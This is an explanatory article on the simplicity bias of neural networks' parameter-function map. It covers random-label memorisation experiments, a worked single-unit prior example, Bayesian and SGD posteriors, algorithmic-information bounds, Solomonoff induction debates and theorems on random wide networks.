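# Simplicity bias of the parameter-function map in neural networks

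## Parameters, functions and the prior that connects them

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, its parameters, to turn an input into an output. When the parameters are set at random, the network computes some functions far more often than others, and the frequent ones tend to be simple. This tendency is the simplicity bias of the parameter-function map. Researchers study it mostly because it might explain why trained networks work on data they were not trained on.

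A neural network consists of layers of units, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias (unrelated to simplicity bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The network's parameters are all its weights and biases. Most of this literature studies classification, where the input might be the pixels of a photograph and the output a label such as "frog" or "truck".

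Training uses a training set, a list of inputs with their correct labels. The parameters start at random values, and an algorithm changes them until the network's outputs match the labels. The standard algorithm is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step it takes a small batch of training examples and computes a loss, a number that shrinks as the outputs get closer to the correct labels. It then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The user, though, wants the network to generalise, which means giving correct labels for inputs outside the training set. The usual measure of generalisation is the error rate on a separate test set.

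### Networks that can memorise and still generalise

Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples. According to classical statistics, a model flexible enough to fit anything can fit the noise in its data, which makes its predictions on new data worse. The statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995 why heavily parameterised networks do not overfit in this way, and Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) still treat his question as open in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

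Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the question its modern form in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. They used the true labels in one run and gave every training image a random label in another. One network, a small version of the Inception architecture with 1,649,402 parameters, reached 100% training accuracy both times. After training on the true labels, without weight decay or random cropping (two common aids against overfitting), it classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. After training on random labels, it classified 9.78% correctly, about what guessing would give with ten classes. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

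No method could have done better than 9.78%, because the random training labels had no connection with the labels of the test images. The perfect fit means that the network has parameter settings for arbitrary labellings and that SGD can find them. Limited capacity therefore cannot explain why the same network generalises from true labels. The two aids against overfitting do not explain it either, since switching both on raised test accuracy only to 89.05%.

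Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n inputs of d numbers each. For all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, at 3,072 numbers per image, this is 123,072 parameters. A network of modest size can therefore represent a function that classifies every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly. The puzzle is why training does not find such a function.

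In a recent follow-up, *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks from independent random starts on the same random labels for CIFAR-10. The networks ended in almost perfect agreement on the training images. On the test images, they grew more confident during training but disagreed more with one another. With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both sets. Attri and Guth also report, from runs they do not plot, that the label a test image receives after random-label training is uniformly distributed across random starts. They suggest that networks exploit no inductive bias (no preference among the functions that fit) when they memorise. That conclusion seems premature, because every image could receive every label equally often across starts even if each network gave similar images similar labels. Ruling this out would require the joint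 distribution of labels over the whole test set.

### From parameters to functions

The puzzle is easier to handle in terms of functions. Given a finite list of inputs, a function is a table with one output for each input. For Boolean functions of n variables, where inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, the list has 2ⁿ entries, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible tables. That is 16 tables for two variables and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for seven.

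Because there are too many possible images to list, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines functions only on the images in the training and test sets. Two networks that label all of these images alike count as the same function, even if they would label other images differently. The probability of a function in such experiments therefore always depends on the chosen set of images.

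Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, define the parameter-function map M as the map from each parameter setting θ to the function the network computes with it. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their weights, leaves every output unchanged.

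To turn this redundancy into probabilities, choose a distribution p(θ) over parameters, commonly the Gaussian from which training would start. The induced prior of a function f is the total probability of all the settings that compute it:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

The indicator 1[M(θ) = f] equals 1 when the setting θ computes f and 0 otherwise. If p is uniform over a bounded region, P(f) is the fraction of that region's volume where θ computes f. In Bayesian terms, a prior is a distribution that holds before any data come in. The term fits here because P(f) is the chance that the network computes f before SGD takes its first step. The uniform measure over functions, by contrast, gives every table the same probability.

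### Twenty-seven settings of one unit

A small example, constructed for this reference, shows how far the two can differ. A single unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b exceeds 0, and 0 otherwise. Each of w₁, w₂ and b is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, so there are 27 parameter settings. There are 16 possible functions from the two inputs to the output.

We write each function as its outputs on (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), in that order. These outputs are 1 exactly when b, w₂ + b, w₁ + b and w₁ + w₂ + b, respectively, exceed 0.

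- With b = −1, the first three sums never exceed 0, and the fourth does so only if both weights are 1. Eight settings compute constant 0 and one computes AND (0001).
- With b = 0, the four settings in which neither weight is 1 compute constant 0. The other five compute 0100, 0101, 0010, 0011 and 0111, once each.
- With b = 1, the four settings in which neither weight is −1 compute constant 1. The other five compute 1000, 1100, 1101, 1010 and 1011, once each.

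| Function | Settings | Induced prior | Uniform measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 12 | 12/27 ≈ 0.444 | 1/16 ≈ 0.063 |
| Constant 1 | 4 | 4/27 ≈ 0.148 | 1/16 |
| Each of 11 others, among them AND, OR, x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1/27 ≈ 0.037 | 1/16 |
| Each of XOR (0110), XNOR (1001) and NAND (1110) | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |

The two constants together take 16/27 of the probability, nearly 60%, where the uniform measure gives them an eighth.

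The zeros in the last row have different causes. To compute XOR, the unit would need b ≤ 0, w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, so the unit outputs 1 on (1,1), where XOR requires 0. No real-valued weights can therefore compute XOR, and a similar argument excludes XNOR. NAND can be computed with w₁ = w₂ = −1 and b = 2, but this b is out of range. The gap between the two constant functions also results from the set-up, in which a sum of exactly 0 counts as output 0. If b can only be 0 or 1, each constant function gets 4 of the 18 settings. P(f) depends on both the architecture and the distribution over its parameters.

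A single unit is not enough to establish a simplicity bias. Its prior favors constant functions, which are simple by any measure, but the other functions it can compute are equally probable, so AND is exactly as probable as x₁. Whether simpler functions are progressively more probable in large networks has to be measured, using Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the function) or a computable proxy.

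### What data do to the prior

Suppose a training set S now fixes the outputs for some of the inputs. Bayes' rule gives the probability of f in the light of S:

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

With noise-free labels the likelihood P(S|f) is 1 if f agrees with every label in S and 0 if it gets even one wrong. P(S) is then the sum of P(f) over all functions that fit, which is also the probability that a random network fits the training set outright. So the Bayesian posterior P_B(f|S) is 0 for a function that does not fit and P(f)/P(S) for one that does. For two fitting functions f and g the denominator cancels:

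P_B(f|S) / P_B(g|S) = P(f) / P(g)

The data rule out some functions but don't change the relative probabilities of the rest, so any preference between two functions that fit equally well comes from the prior.

In the small case, let the training set be the single observation f(1,1) = 1. Ten parameter settings fit it: four that compute constant 1, and one each for AND, OR, x₁, x₂, 1011 and 1101. Constant 1 therefore has posterior probability 4/10. Under the uniform measure, eight truth tables fit, so constant 1 has posterior probability 1/8. The observation also raises the probability that f(0,1) = 1 from 9/27 to 7/10, even though (0,1) is not in the training set. Under the uniform measure, that probability stays at 1/2.

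A second observation, f(0,0) = 0, rules out constant 1. AND, OR, x₁ and x₂ remain with one setting each, so each has posterior 1/4. They are the only four tables that fit, so the uniform measure also gives each 1/4. A prior helps only to the extent that it gives different probabilities to the functions that still fit the data. This prior's only useful preference was for constants, so with both ruled out, it predicts the remaining outputs no better than a coin flip.

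### Why a uniform choice stays at chance

Suppose a learner picks uniformly at random from all the functions that fit S, and let x be any input outside S. Each of these functions has exactly one partner that differs from it only at x, and the partner also fits S because x is not in S. So half of the functions output 1 at x and half output 0, and the learner is right with probability 1/2 whatever the true label is. With C classes, the probability is 1/C. More training data reduces the number of unseen inputs but does not improve accuracy on those that remain.

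Mingard, Rees and colleagues included such a uniform learner for comparison in their experiments on Boolean functions of seven variables. When 64 of the 128 inputs form the training set, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) fit it, and the learner did no better than chance. Only about 83 million of these functions, fewer than five in a trillion, make at most six mistakes on the 64 unseen inputs.

The no-free-lunch theorems put the uniform measure on the problems rather than on the learner. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove a version in which the target function is drawn uniformly from all functions with k possible labels. Every learning algorithm then has expected error (k − 1)/k on unseen inputs, because the training labels carry no information about the rest. Lattimore and Hutter point out that someone with a uniform prior over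 sky colours who had seen a blue sky for a thousand years would have to regard green as just as likely as blue tomorrow.

A learner with its own prior can therefore beat chance on some targets only by doing worse than chance on others. For example, after conditioning on f(1,1) = 1, the single unit's posterior assigns probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 to output 1 on the other three inputs. Its expected accuracy on those inputs is 2/3 if the target is constant 1 and 1/3 if the target is AND. Averaged over all eight tables that fit the observation, its expected accuracy is 1/2.

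Real problems plainly do not resemble uniform draws, so this result need not apply to them. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and other datasets to far below the length that uniformly random labels would almost certainly need. A learner can exploit this structure, but its prior must still favor the right kind of function. Lattimore and Hutter also note that some non-uniform distributions over problems have enough symmetry that every algorithm does equally well on them.

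PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that bounds the error of randomised learners, puts a number on how well a prior suits the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues apply it to a learner that samples from P_B after m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the learner's expected error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

A large P(S) gives a low bound on the error, so if random networks fit the training set comparatively often, the ones that fit should also do well on new inputs. Under the uniform measure, P(S) is 2⁻ᵐ for m binary labels. The right-hand side then exceeds ln 2 and the bound on ε is above 1/2, which does not guarantee better accuracy than chance.

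### Guess and Check

One can sample directly from the posterior by drawing random parameters until the network fits the whole training set S. Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used this procedure as a "guess-and-check" optimiser, and later papers kept the name. For a function f that fits S, the probability that the t-th draw is the first to fit and also computes f is (1 − P(S))ᵗ⁻¹ P(f). Summing over all t gives P(f)/P(S), which is P_B(f|S), so an accepted network is an exact draw from the Bayesian posterior. Since the procedure uses no gradients, any generalisation must come from the architecture, the parameter distribution and the data.

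The drawback of Guess and Check is the number of draws it needs, which averages 1/P(S). This is 2.7 for the unit with f(1,1) = 1 but grows quickly with the size of the training set. If random networks behaved like uniformly random functions, 30 binary labels would take about a billion draws. A simplicity bias can raise or lower this number. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), which uses the acceptance rate of Guess and Check to estimate P(S), warns that random networks may lean towards constant predictions and so fit a small training set less often than random functions do. This happens with the single unit, which satisfies f(0,0) = 0 and f(1,1) = 1 in 4 of 27 settings, about 15%, compared with 25% under the uniform measure. Because so many draws are needed, direct tests of Guess and Check have used small training sets, which limits what they can show about networks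 in ordinary use.

### The distribution that training produces

Practitioners do not guess and check; they run SGD. The optimiser distribution P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that training from a random start ends at f. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues write it as

P_SGD(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ′) = f] P(θ′|θ, S) p(θ) dθ dθ′

where θ is the starting point and P(θ′|θ, S) is the probability that training on S leads from θ to θ′. In their main experiments training stops after the first pass through the data that leaves zero training error, and they discard runs that never get that far. To estimate the distribution they train between 10⁴ and 10⁶ networks for each experiment and count how often each function appears. A function with probability well below one in a million will usually not appear at all.

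P_B(f|S) is the share of parameter settings fitting S that produce f, weighted by p(θ). P_SGD(f|S) is roughly the size of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training arrives at f. These definitions don't require the two to agree. A function could fill a large volume that SGD rarely enters, or a small region that SGD reaches from a wide range of starting points. Learning rate, batch size, choice of loss and stopping point can all affect P_SGD but don't appear in P_B. To extend their error bound to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues have to assume that SGD samples the zero-error region "close to uniformly", an assumption they call informal.

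The uniform measure over functions predicts P_SGD poorly, since it implies 10% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, where Zhang and colleagues obtained 85.75%. This matters beyond image classifiers because some arguments about future AI agents rest on similar uniform measures. The induced prior is the obvious replacement. If P_B and P_SGD nearly coincide, then the architecture and the starting distribution account for most of the generalisation, and SGD is mainly a fast way to reach what Guess and Check would take impractically long to reach. If they differ widely, gradient descent adds a bias of its own. The two could also have the same average test error but favour different functions, or agree at one training set size and differ at another. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe the experimental results so far as "seemingly contradictory" and suspect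 that the size of the training set is the reason.

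## The argument from algorithmic information theory

The single unit in the earlier example favoured constant functions, but that is no reason to expect larger networks to favour simple functions in general. The usual argument that they do comes from algorithmic information theory, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin founded in the 1960s.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a binary string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The truth table of a Boolean function of seven variables is a string of 128 bits. A short program can print the 128 zeros of the constant function 0. A table filled in by coin flips usually has no program much shorter than a list of its entries. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁸ programs are shorter than 108 bits, so fewer than one in a million of the 2¹²⁸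 tables can be compressed by more than 20 bits.

By the invariance theorem, K depends on the machine, or equivalently on the programming language, only up to a constant. If a 500-bit translator lets machine V run programs written for machine U, no string is more than 500 bits more complex on V than on U. The constant hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can exceed the length of a 128-bit table. In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher of science Tom Sterkenburg stresses that it matters whether we choose the machines or the string first. If we fix two machines and let the string grow, the difference in its complexity per bit shrinks to zero, but if we fix the string first, we can find two machines on which its complexity differs by any amount we like.

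No program can compute K for every string, so experiments use a stand-in, K̃, usually Lempel-Ziv complexity. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it is no longer a copy of something earlier. For a string of n bits, the complexity is log₂ n times the average number of words from a forward and a backward reading. The complexity of a constant string is defined as log₂ n.

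With the inputs in the usual counting order, a constant table of 128 entries has complexity 7. The function that returns the seventh input has the table 0101…, which splits into three words (0, 1 and one long copy), so its complexity is 21. The function that returns the sixth input has the table 00110011…, which splits into four words, so its complexity is 28. These two functions differ only in how we number the inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the string depends on the order of the inputs, which is not a feature of the function itself.

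### From random programs to random inputs

Suppose a universal machine reads coin flips as its program. By convention no valid program is the beginning of another, so a program of l bits comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ. The shortest program for x alone then gives x a probability of at least 2 to the power −K(x). The harder half of the result is due to Leonid Levin, who proved in 1974 that all the longer programs for x together raise this by at most a constant factor:

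2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + O(1))

Here O(1) is a term that does not depend on x. This result, the coding theorem, means that each extra bit of complexity roughly halves the probability of an output.

A neural network is not a universal machine, since it returns an output for every parameter setting and never runs forever. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derive a weaker result for maps of this kind. Let g be a map from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs, and let n be the size of the input set. Given g and n, a short program can run through every input, record the outputs and work out how often each one appears. It can then give each output a codeword, with shorter codewords for more frequent outputs. A standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, needs about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits for output x. The codeword and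 this fixed program together describe x, so

K(x|g, n) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + O(1), and therefore P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|g, n) + O(1))

where K(x|g, n) is the length of the shortest program for x when g and n come free. An output that appears often must have a short description, because its place in the tally is one.

For the single unit with 27 settings, this code uses 3 bits for constant 0 and 6 for AND. The code doesn't help here because the whole truth table is only 4 bits long. The argument requires outputs long enough for the constant terms to be negligible.

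It also needs a map that is itself simple. If g and n take few bits to describe compared with a typical output, supplying them free saves little, and K(x|g, n) is close to K(x). Dingle and colleagues then replace K with K̃ and put the unknown constants into two numbers, a > 0 and b, which depend on the map but not on x:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

They call this step an ansatz, an educated guess at the form of the answer. Valle Pérez and colleagues write the exponent with +b, which only changes the sign convention.

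To estimate a, Dingle and colleagues assume that the bound falls to the average probability, 1/N_O for N_O possible outputs, at the highest complexity. With b = 0 this gives a ≈ log₂(N_O) / max K̃. Their default for b is 0, but a modest sample of outputs can fix it better. They tried the bound on several maps that have nothing to do with neural networks:

| Map | Estimated a | b, from sampled data | Share of outputs that take half the inputs |
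|---|---|---|---|
| RNA sequence of 55 letters → folded structure | 0.32 | 3.2 | under 0.1% |
| Parameters of a model of the body clock → concentration curve | 0.31 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Random noise → trading signals in a financial model | 0.60 | −4.38 | 0.6% |
| Growth rules → branching plant shape | 0.13 | 2.41 | 3% |

In all four maps, probability fell steeply with complexity, and the estimated slope worked well. For the body clock, most randomly generated outputs lay within a factor of 10 to 100 of the bound. The estimate of *a*, the slope, failed on another map, a simple thresholded matrix, and Dingle and colleagues had to fit the slope to the data. They suspect the estimate failed because a large fraction of inputs gave a single output, all zeros. It may fail for neural networks too, since they can also put much of their probability on constant functions.

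### Whether neural networks qualify

Dingle and colleagues state five conditions. The map must be simple, and it must have far more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can come from more inputs than others. The number of outputs must also be large. The map must be nonlinear, because under a linear map no output is more likely than another. Finally, it must be "well behaved", meaning that it should not mostly produce pseudorandom strings such as the digits of π. A short program can print those digits, but a compression algorithm would rate them as highly complex.

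For a neural network, the inputs to the map are the parameters and each output is a whole function. Valle Pérez and colleagues go through the conditions for Boolean functions of n variables. Computing the map only requires putting the parameters into the architecture and evaluating the network on every input. They estimate that the length of the map's description grows like the logarithm of n, while a typical function takes 2ⁿ bits to describe (their appendix has 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is the number of functions). The map is also redundant, with far more possible inputs than outputs. Their small network, with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, has 2,001 parameters. At 32 bits each, that is about 64,000 bits of input for 128 bits of output. The map is also nonlinear and can produce a great many functions.

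They call good behaviour "perhaps the least understood condition". Part of their evidence for it is that no function in their samples had both high probability and high Lempel-Ziv complexity. This is a reasonable check, but the theory was supposed to predict that result, so it can't count as independent support.

The argument requires the map itself to be simple, and a map that fails this condition shows why. Dingle and colleagues multiplied binary vectors of length 32 by a fixed matrix of random +1s and −1s and set each entry of the result to 0 or 1 according to its sign. More than half the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but an output's probability had no relation to its complexity. When they built the matrix from shifted copies of a single row, a simplicity bias appeared only if that row was very simple. The map resembles one layer of a neural network, but it is not evidence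 against Valle Pérez and colleagues, because its random weights are part of the map and make it complex, whereas in the parameter-function map the weights are the inputs we sample.

The argument above works for Boolean functions because a short program can list all 128 inputs. It is harder to apply to images. For 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, the map includes the photographs, which take far more bits to describe than 1,000 labels do, so the map is not simple relative to its outputs. The bound with K(x|g, n) still holds, so a probable labelling must be simple given the photographs. The rule "label 1 if the top half is brighter" might produce such a labelling, although the string of 1,000 labels could look random on its own. For real data, the theory therefore supports a bias towards labellings that are simple given the inputs, and compressing the label string alone would be the wrong way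 to look for it.

### What an upper bound leaves open

A map with no bias satisfies the bound. If each of the N_O outputs has probability 1/N_O, they all lie on or below the bound, which falls to 1/N_O only at the greatest complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that the argument does "not prove that maps are biased". It implies that if some functions have much more than their share of the probability, they must be simple. Researchers have to measure whether a given network has such functions, and they have done so in experiments on random networks.

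The bound also allows simple outputs to be rare. XOR, for example, is a simple function that the single unit never computes. Dingle and colleagues found many outputs well below the bound in the maps they studied, and they list the reason as an open question. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, a follow-up from 2020, answers part of this question by showing that the further an output lies below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. Simple inputs are scarce, so these outputs can't have much probability in total. A random input therefore usually produces an output near the bound, even though an output picked evenly from all outputs usually isn't near it.

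The unknown constants weaken the whole argument, since the proofs control them only for very complex outputs. Dingle and colleagues find it "perhaps surprising" that the bound works on small systems. The theory has not become much more definite since. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024), which systems will show the bias "has yet to be determined". *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) lists deep neural networks among the systems that show it, and states that the constants a and b can be fitted with little sampling and often predicted without any.

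### A probable function and a probable complexity

Under simplicity bias, any particular simple function is more probable than any particular complex one. It does not follow that a randomly drawn network will probably compute a simple function, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. People often merge these two claims.

There are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−aK), the total probability of complexity K is

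P(K) ∝ 2ᴷ × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

With a = 1 the two factors cancel and P(K) is flat, so a draw is as likely to have one complexity as another. With a below 1, the growing number of complex functions wins and most draws are complex. Only with a above 1 does the typical draw become simple. (For true Kolmogorov complexity the count must fall slightly short of 2ᴷ, since the probabilities have to add up to at most 1 however far K runs.)

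A toy model makes the difference concrete. Let there be exactly 2ᴷ functions at each complexity K from 1 to 128.

| Slope a | One function with K = 1 is more probable than one with K = 128 by a factor of | Chance that a draw has K ≤ 20 | Labels needed to learn a target with K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform measure) | 1 | 3 × 10⁻³³ | 129 |
| 0.9 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 0.04% | 35 |
| 1 | 2 × 10³⁸ | 16% | 27 |
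| 1.1 | 10⁴² | 75% | 26 |

At a slope of 0.9, a simple function is 34 orders of magnitude more likely to be drawn than a complex one, but half of all draws still produce functions with a complexity of 119 or more.

The last column shows which of the two claims matters for learning. It gives the number of labels at which the target's weight equals the combined weight of all other functions that fit the labels. The calculation assumes that each of these other functions fits m binary labels by chance, with probability 2⁻ᵐ. Those of complexity K that fit then have a total weight of about 2^((1−a)K − m), while the target keeps its full weight of 2^(−20a). With a flat P(K) this takes 27 labels, even though five in six random draws are more complex than the target before any data is seen. A slope of 0.9 takes 35. The uniform measure takes 129, one more than the number of possible inputs, so it never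 generalises. (The model ignores functions that differ from the target only on a few unseen inputs, but those generalise nearly as well.) So a network whose random draws are mostly complex can still learn simple targets from little data, provided that each simple function is sufficiently more probable than each complex one.

Whether a map produces mostly complex outputs depends on how its slope compares with the growth in the number of outputs. Lempel-Ziv complexity is on a different scale from K, and on that scale the number of outputs need not double with each unit. The fitted slopes of 0.13 to 0.60 in the earlier table are therefore not evidence that those maps produce mostly complex outputs. If the number of outputs grows exponentially and reaches about N_O at the highest complexity, its growth rate is log₂(N_O) / max K̃, which is the estimate of a. This estimate assumes a roughly flat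 P(K̃), so P(K) must be measured to find out how far a real network departs from it.

### Solomonoff induction and the choice of language

The coding theorem began as part of a theory of prediction. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian inference with a prior over all computer programs, in which a program of l bits gets weight 2⁻ˡ. In effect, it predicts by a weighted vote among the programs that agree with the data so far. Its main attraction is that, under the usual logarithmic score, a predictor with a program of 1,000 bits can beat it by at most about 1,000 bits in total, however long the sequence is.

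Mingard, Rees and colleagues compare this with the prior of a neural network. In both cases, they write, the prior includes all hypotheses in principle and gives exponentially more weight to simpler ones. They describe the similarity as qualitative. If the similarity were more than qualitative, it might explain why networks generalise, since the networks would be approximating an ideal form of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation.

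Sterkenburg argues that the comparison adds very little, partly because every prior is a simplicity bias in some language. For any distribution, we can write a code that gives probable objects short descriptions, which makes them the simple ones in that code. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, grant this even though they defend Solomonoff's approach. They give an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where a learner has seen f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The natural guess is f(x) = x, so that f(0) = 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fits as well and gives f(0) = 9. Although there are more cubics than straight lines, this cubic also belongs to the family x³ − 4x² + cx + d, which has 361 members, the same number as the straight lines. In a language that takes x³ − 4x² as its starting point, the cubic is the simple choice.

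The invariance theorem is supposed to solve this problem for Solomonoff's theory, but it doesn't limit the size of the constant that bounds how much complexities differ between universal machines. For any given sequence, two universal machines can assign probabilities whose ratio is as large as we like. Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity plays any role in the theory's predictive guarantee, which holds because the mixture gives some weight to every candidate predictor. One can derive the same class of priors from starting distributions that don't systematically favor shorter programs, and the guarantee still holds.

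His remaining objection is the most relevant to neural networks. Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, and an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor can be universal in the same way. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives probability 1/2 or less. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Any actual network is a computable predictor, so it must have some restrictive bias of its own. Calling the network an approximation to Solomonoff induction gives no specific information about that bias, because every computable predictor is such an approximation for a suitable universal machine and suitable limits on running time.

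Ebtekar and colleagues respond by replacing absolute simplicity with a measure of how accessible information is from a given "vantage point", meaning everything the predictor already has at hand. The text of *Hamlet* takes many pages to spell out, but a reader who owns the play needs only its title. They prove that a rival can beat their version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data. This makes the choice of language much less of a problem, since the language now reflects what the predictor knows, but the predictor still needs a starting point. They argue that past success can't justify a bias either, because learning which bias to adopt is itself a learning problem, subject to the same no-free-lunch result. Their ideal predictor also remains uncomputable, so Putnam's argument still applies to any predictor we could build.

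For the parameter-function map, Sterkenburg seems right that the bias describes one preference and does not justify Occam's razor. The description is still informative because Lempel-Ziv complexity comes from data compression, and its inventors did not have neural networks in mind. Its match with P(f) is therefore a discovery, whereas a code written after looking at P(f) would match trivially. Sterkenburg calls the finding "interesting and possibly significant", but only as a starting point. Explaining generalisation also requires that the functions people want networks to learn be simple in roughly the same sense. That is a fact about the world, so it needs evidence such as the compression of real labels by Goldblum and colleagues, which no theorem about programs could replace.

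### Small weights and large volumes

A recent theorem connects Kolmogorov complexity to neural networks by a different route, through the size of the weights. Engineers often add weight decay to training, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, and networks trained this way tend to generalise better. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, offers a reason. Among all the networks that compute a function f, consider the one with the smallest weight norm ‖θ‖, a measure of the overall size of the weights. Then, as K(f) grows,

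min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

Here ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each raised to the power p, and δ is the smallest non-zero weight the network can store. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1, so the title leaves out a logarithm. For a function whose shortest program is a million bits long, the right-hand side is about 50,000.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. Every non-zero weight adds at least δᵖ to the sum, so a small norm means few non-zero weights. The proof turns a network with N non-zero weights into a program by listing their positions and values, which takes about N log₂ N bits. It turns a program into a network by storing the program's bits in the pattern of zeros and non-zeros in a large, sparse matrix. A small circuit reads the pattern, and a fixed set of further weights runs the program.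 Each non-zero weight therefore carries about log₂ K bits. The construction needs fixed-precision weights and a network that applies the same layers repeatedly with a growing memory, so that it can run any program. Ordinary image classifiers are not networks of this kind.

Musat also shows that, with a suitable strength of weight decay, the best possible network compresses the data asymptotically as well as the most probable function under a prior proportional to 2^(−K(f)). The result covers only the global optimum, and Musat doesn't claim that training finds it. Choosing the strength of the decay also requires a rough idea of how short the best description is.

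This does not prove simplicity bias, because small norm and large volume are different properties. The minimum norm depends only on the smallest parameter setting that computes f, whereas P(f) is the total probability of all the settings that do. Neither determines the other, even among the 27 settings of the single unit. The function x₂ and constant 1 both have a smallest setting with one non-zero parameter, but constant 1 has four settings and x₂ has one. AND needs all three parameters to be non-zero, yet it is exactly as probable as x₂.

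Musat examined the prior directly for the theorem's looped networks and got a partly negative result. When each weight is drawn independently and the network grows without limit, the result depends on the expected number of non-zero weights. If that number also grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If it stays finite, almost every network produces no output for any input. To produce output, some internal coordinate must have a non-zero weight leading in and another leading out, and such pairs become vanishingly rare. With 100 non-zero weights expected among 100 million, the proof shows that the chance of a network ever emitting a symbol or halting is at most about 1 in 5,000.

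One also cannot define a prior that falls exponentially with the minimum norm, because the probabilities would add up to infinity. The number of functions with norm N (in units of δᵖ) grows roughly like 2 to the power N log₂ N, which is faster than any exponential penalty can offset. Musat leaves open whether random weights with an unlimited expected norm could still give a sensible prior over programs. The theorem does not cover ordinary networks, which have a fixed number of layers and no loop, so the evidence on their P(f) has to come from other proofs and from sampling.

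## Theorems about random networks

The coding-theorem bound limits how probable a complex function can be, but it does not show that any particular network is biased. Proving bias requires simplifying the network, so some theorems assume infinitely wide layers, and others restrict the weights to a few values or remove the non-linearity. Most also replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that is easier to calculate, such as the number of input bits one must flip to change the output.

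### Wide networks and nearby inputs

In a random network, all weights and biases are drawn from zero-mean Gaussian distributions. For a fixed input, each unit sums contributions from every unit in the layer below. If that layer is very wide, the sum has many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian. The variance of each weight shrinks as the layer widens, which keeps the sum finite. By the same reasoning, in the limit of infinite width, the outputs on any list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Its mean here is zero everywhere, so it is fully specified by its kernel, a formula for how strongly the outputs on any two inputs vary together.

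*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) applies this limit to networks that sort strings of n bits, each written as −1 or 1, into two classes by the sign of the output. The correlation F(t) between the outputs on two strings then depends only on their overlap t, which is 1 for identical strings and falls by 2/n for each bit in which they differ. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit returns its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For these networks, F(t) is never below t, and its slope at t = 1, written F′(1), is at most 1. Flipping one bit therefore changes the output by a random amount whose variance is at most about 4/n of the output's variance. With 1,000 bits, the typical change is about 6% of the typical output, which is rarely enough to reverse the sign.

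If successive flips changed the output independently, their effects would add up to the size of the output after n/(4F′(1)) flips, which is at least n/4. This estimate is heuristic, but De Palma and colleagues prove that the number of random flips needed to change the label grows in proportion to n. In their simulations of networks with two hidden layers, changing the label took about n/3 random flips.

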